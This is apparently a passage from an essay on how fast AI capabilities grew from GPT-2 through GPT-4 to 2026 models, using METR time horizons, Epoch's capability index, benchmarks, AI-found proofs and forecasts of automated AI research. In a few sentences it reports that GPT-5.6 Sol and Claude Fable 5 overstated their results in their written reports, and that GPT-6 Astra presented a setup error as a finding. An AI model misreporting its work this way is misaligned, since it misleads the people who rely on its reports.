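The last row reflects METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon of the leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months.

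The horizon grew 150-fold in the 49 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Another 150-fold increase from GPT-4's five minutes gives 12.5 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached by February 2026, 35 months after GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is well past a 40-hour working week.

This was faster than well-informed people expected. In 2025, Todd projected about six hours for the end of 2026. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Two months later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

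### Is every doubling worth the same?

Comparing the jumps this way assumes that going from two seconds to five minutes is as hard as going from five minutes to 12.5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested a version of that assumption by recalculating the horizons of 26 models on 228 METR tasks. METR assumes that tasks get harder for models in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need to complete them. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

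GPT-4's five minutes falls inside the flat stretch, which makes the second jump look larger than it should. A rough correction is to leave that stretch out. The first jump then runs from 2 seconds to 2 minutes, a factor of 60, and the second from 30 minutes to 40 hours, a factor of 80. The second is still larger, but only slightly. To match the first jump, a model now has to reach 30 hours, so Claude Opus 4.6 no longer qualifies, but GPT-6 Astra does. This correction assumes that the curve is equally steep on both sides of the flat stretch.

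Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks matters less for this comparison. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) shows that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor cancels out when we divide one by another. One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

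### Running out of hard tasks

METR estimates the halfway point from which tasks a model completes and which it fails. Once a model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to locate that point. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what the larger collection could measure. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 64 to nearly 800 times GPT-4's horizon.

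Long tasks are also difficult to time. People in the original study had to stop after eight hours, and Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but its full title still says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

More importantly, these tasks may not resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that the best model of September 2026 can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this task length is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure from Google's, which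 implies lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Those ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare the best model available with the models the two companies were measuring. When Naam corrects for this, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large. Some of the remaining gap may come from impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of real requests were impossible, no model could succeed on 80% of them.

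If every model's horizon on real work were a thirtieth of its benchmark horizon, both would have grown by the same factor since GPT-4, and the comparison between the two jumps wouldn't change. But Naam argues that the gap between the two horizons is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. That would make the second jump smaller on real work than on METR's tasks. Nobody has comparable data for GPT-4, so the size of the second jump on real work is unknown.

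### An index without GPT-2

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but it can't measure the first jump because Epoch AI's table begins with models released in February 2023.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166, later 169 |
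| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last score is from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. A week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. GPT-6 Astra has two scores because published figures shift by a few points as the index is updated. Claude Fable 5.2 is 48 points above GPT-4, 2.4 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The weakest models in the table give a rough idea of where GPT-2 might be. Cerebras-GPT-13B, which has nearly nine times GPT-2's parameters, scores 82. If GPT-2 would score no higher, the first jump was at least 44 points, close to the 48 gained since GPT-4. But GPT-2 could be far lower. A 2023 coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, scores 63, and a weak chatbot from the same year scores 54, with a 90% interval from 33 to 72. If GPT-2 would score 60, the first jump was 66 points,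 and the gain since GPT-4 is about three quarters of that. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score would be about 190 at the end of 2027, or 64 points above GPT-4. The index therefore doesn't rule out a second jump of equal size by then, but it can't show that one has already happened.

A score for GPT-2 wouldn't fully solve the problem either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale with equal steps, as on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI capability has one. A small rise in a benchmark score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The time horizon avoids part of this difficulty because hours of human work are a meaningful unit outside the test. But as Fithian's flat stretch shows, equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty.

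Combining subjects also hides differences between them. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering when its overall score was 166. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but reached 167 in software engineering.

### Tests that new models can't fail

Few individual benchmarks can measure both jumps, because a test easy enough to give GPT-2 a meaningful score is usually too easy for current models. On HellaSwag, for example, GPT-4 already scored within half a point of humans, so later models had little room to show improvement.

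Harder tests show a similar rise from failure to near-perfect scores. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the AMC 10 mathematics contest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released that test in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%.

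Results like these depend partly on how the test is run. In November, ARC Prize verified a perfect score for GPT-6.2 Astra using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Both scores are far above the March results, but such a fast rise partly reflects how quickly developers can adapt to a particular test.

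### Theorems that nobody had proved

GPT-4 was tested on exam questions with known answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to answer mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that Claude had found, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz,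 who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

Other results were in physics. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. The "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills prize problem was still open in late November. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved a 2008 quantum-computing conjecture by its third day of work.

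These proofs are the best evidence that the second jump brought a difference in kind. Aschenbrenner's comparison with school ages doesn't cover them, since a very good student learns known mathematics and almost no professional mathematician solves a problem this famous. GPT-4 could not have produced such a proof with any prompting, just as GPT-2 could not have passed a bar exam.

They don't show that models can do a mathematician's whole job. People chose the problems, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Companies announce successes without listing the problems their models failed to solve. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a computer can check a proof however strange or long.

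### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude do?

Anthropic has published the strongest figures for the claim that models can do an AI researcher's job. According to Infobae, the company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line.

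In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures call for caution because Anthropic's own models rated the work. In Epoch AI's November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

The amount of code is also a poor guide to how much research gets done, because engineers who can write code easily also write more code of little value. When Anthropic's code output per person was eight times what it had been, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated that individual researchers were plausibly a little more than twice as productive. METR's *Notes* also report that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

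METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect of a better model more directly. Researchers randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear numerical target, so the speed-up may not carry over to the rest of a researcher's work.

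METR also examined Anthropic from the inside, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

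Outsiders can't check most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic sped up in late 2025 because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If nostalgebraist is right, AI researchers deserve much less of the credit.

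Even if METR is right, the pace of progress only doubled while the amount of code grew 45-fold, so writing code was not the main thing holding research back. OpenAI's description of its models also falls short of Aschenbrenner's standard. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and said AGI had arrived.

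### What happens when models do the whole job?

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

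A score of 65% can overstate how close models are to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements first, and someone still has to find and correct every mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, whereas a careful human researcher would have suspected the setup.

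Models do sometimes produce acceptable work. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the study because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. It now partly automates that step. When Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, models failed every task.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found more progress, but still none of the six models it tested met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the ECI, which suggests that the index is a poor guide to performance on this kind of work.

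Inventing a new method is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated these results in their written reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores don't measure invention.

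In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from other scientists' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original scientists rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but as in Epoch AI's findings, the agents ran the experiments competently and showed poor judgement about what they had found.

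Models also complete only a small share of ordinary freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on whole paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead. That is rapid growth, but the best model still fails about five out of six projects.

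### Google's steadier line

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above that trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

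Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the one before, help from AI may keep up a pace of progress that would otherwise slow. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But his interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Google DeepMind has not published a measurement that supports it.

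### Why do open-ended tasks lag?

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score thousands of attempts quickly. Nobody can score a new research direction that way, because testing it may take months, and experts may still disagree afterwards about whether it was good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this is why coding and mathematics have advanced faster than work that depends on judgement.

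In METR's own tests, models were more useful on a task with a measurable result than on tasks that required judgment. People sped up a script much sooner when they used a newer model, and they could check each change by timing the script. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

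The same property makes a task easy to measure. Benchmark designers prefer questions that a computer can grade, so tests over-represent the kinds of work that models have been trained on most. Hong and colleagues point out that developers also sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

Open-ended work also lacks the warning signs that help a model correct itself. An exam question contains everything the model needs, and a proof checker rejects a false step. A researcher has to decide what to test, notice when the equipment is faulty and judge whether a result matters. GPT-6 Astra had no warning that its token limit was wrong, so it based its conclusion on the error.

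Some of this work could become easier to check. Lean lets computers check proofs, which people review slowly, and parts of AI research already have numerical targets, such as lower loss or faster training. Forecasters' main disagreements include how much of the rest of research could become easier to check.

### When will AI take over the research?

The forecasts in the table are for different events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asks when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Other forecasters ask when AI will match the best researchers, or when it will automate nearly all of the work.

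| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
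| Thomas Kwa's model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | about 2032 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | 2040 (median) |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason for their early date. They translate it into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

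They also tried several simpler methods. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of work that Claude leads gives late 2027, and extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate, the median moves to February 2027. Most of these methods depend on one company's data, and the most aggressive result depends on evidence that Anthropic removed from public view. If Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from a late start on reinforcement learning, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

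Patel changed his mind for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he explains that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view. Mathematics is a good precedent for the parts of AI research that have clear targets, but a weaker one for the rest, because experiments take time and scarce chips, and researchers can't use a proof checker to decide which ones to run.

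Erdil's figures, from a debate that Patel published on 27 November, allow for a sudden breakthrough but put full automation 13 years after Aschenbrenner's deadline. The results on whole projects fit such a late date better than the mathematical results do. Full automation requires models to handle the last tasks, which are the hardest to check, and a system that does 90% of a job well still needs a person for the other 10%.

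We can check both ends of the range against METR's trend. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from a working week in September 2026, it will reach about 20 working weeks by the end of 2027. Such a model could complete half of the well-defined software projects that take a person almost five months. Many research projects are shorter than that, so their length would no longer be the obstacle, and models would fail mainly where nobody can specify in advance what a good result looks like.
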